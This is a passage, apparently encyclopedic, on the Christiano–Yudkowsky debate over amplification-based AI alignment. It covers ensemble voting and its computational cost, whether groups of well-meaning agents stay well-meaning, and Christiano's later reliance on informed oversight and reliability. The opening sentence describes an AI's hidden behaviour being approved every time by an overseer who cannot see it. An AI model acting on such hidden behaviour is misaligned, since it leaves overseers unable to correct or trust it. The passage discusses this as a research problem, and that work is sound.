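In Christiano's argument about scores, this is a systematic error, because an overseer who can't see the hidden behaviour approves of it every time.

Yudkowsky also argued that a system of well-meaning agents need not be well-meaning itself. If good people each carried out a few steps of a computer program that none of them understood, their goodness would not affect what the program did. He doubted that agents who could learn basic algebra in a day could together invent advanced mathematical methods, unless they were blindly running a more intelligent program.

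Christiano largely agreed that these difficulties were real, but thought many of them would also affect other approaches to alignment. He wanted to start with weak agents that were not pursuing harmful goals, and combine them without introducing any process that pursued such goals. He said he did not rely on perfect imitation, or on the idea that good parts always make a good whole. Imperfect copies might then make many mistakes but would still be trying to help. He proposed testing such groups of agents on simple tasks to settle the disagreement about what they could achieve.

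They agreed more closely about the slowdown from redundancy. An earlier version of Christiano's plan, as Yudkowsky understood it, involved training a million different predictors of human behaviour, comparing their predictions, and checking disagreements against real people to remove the dishonest predictors. Christiano replied that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable and that even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal, because less careful developers would get ahead. He had also become pessimistic about ways of training so many predictors at once.

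Voting in Christiano's loop happens during training, so the finished agent could still run at normal speed. But in the earlier example, with six votes per capability step, each training answer would take 729 times as much computation. Fewer votes would take less computation but let errors grow. By 2018 Christiano put more hope in examining agents' internal reasoning and verifying their behaviour than in large ensembles. He told Yudkowsky that if either informed oversight or reliability proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.
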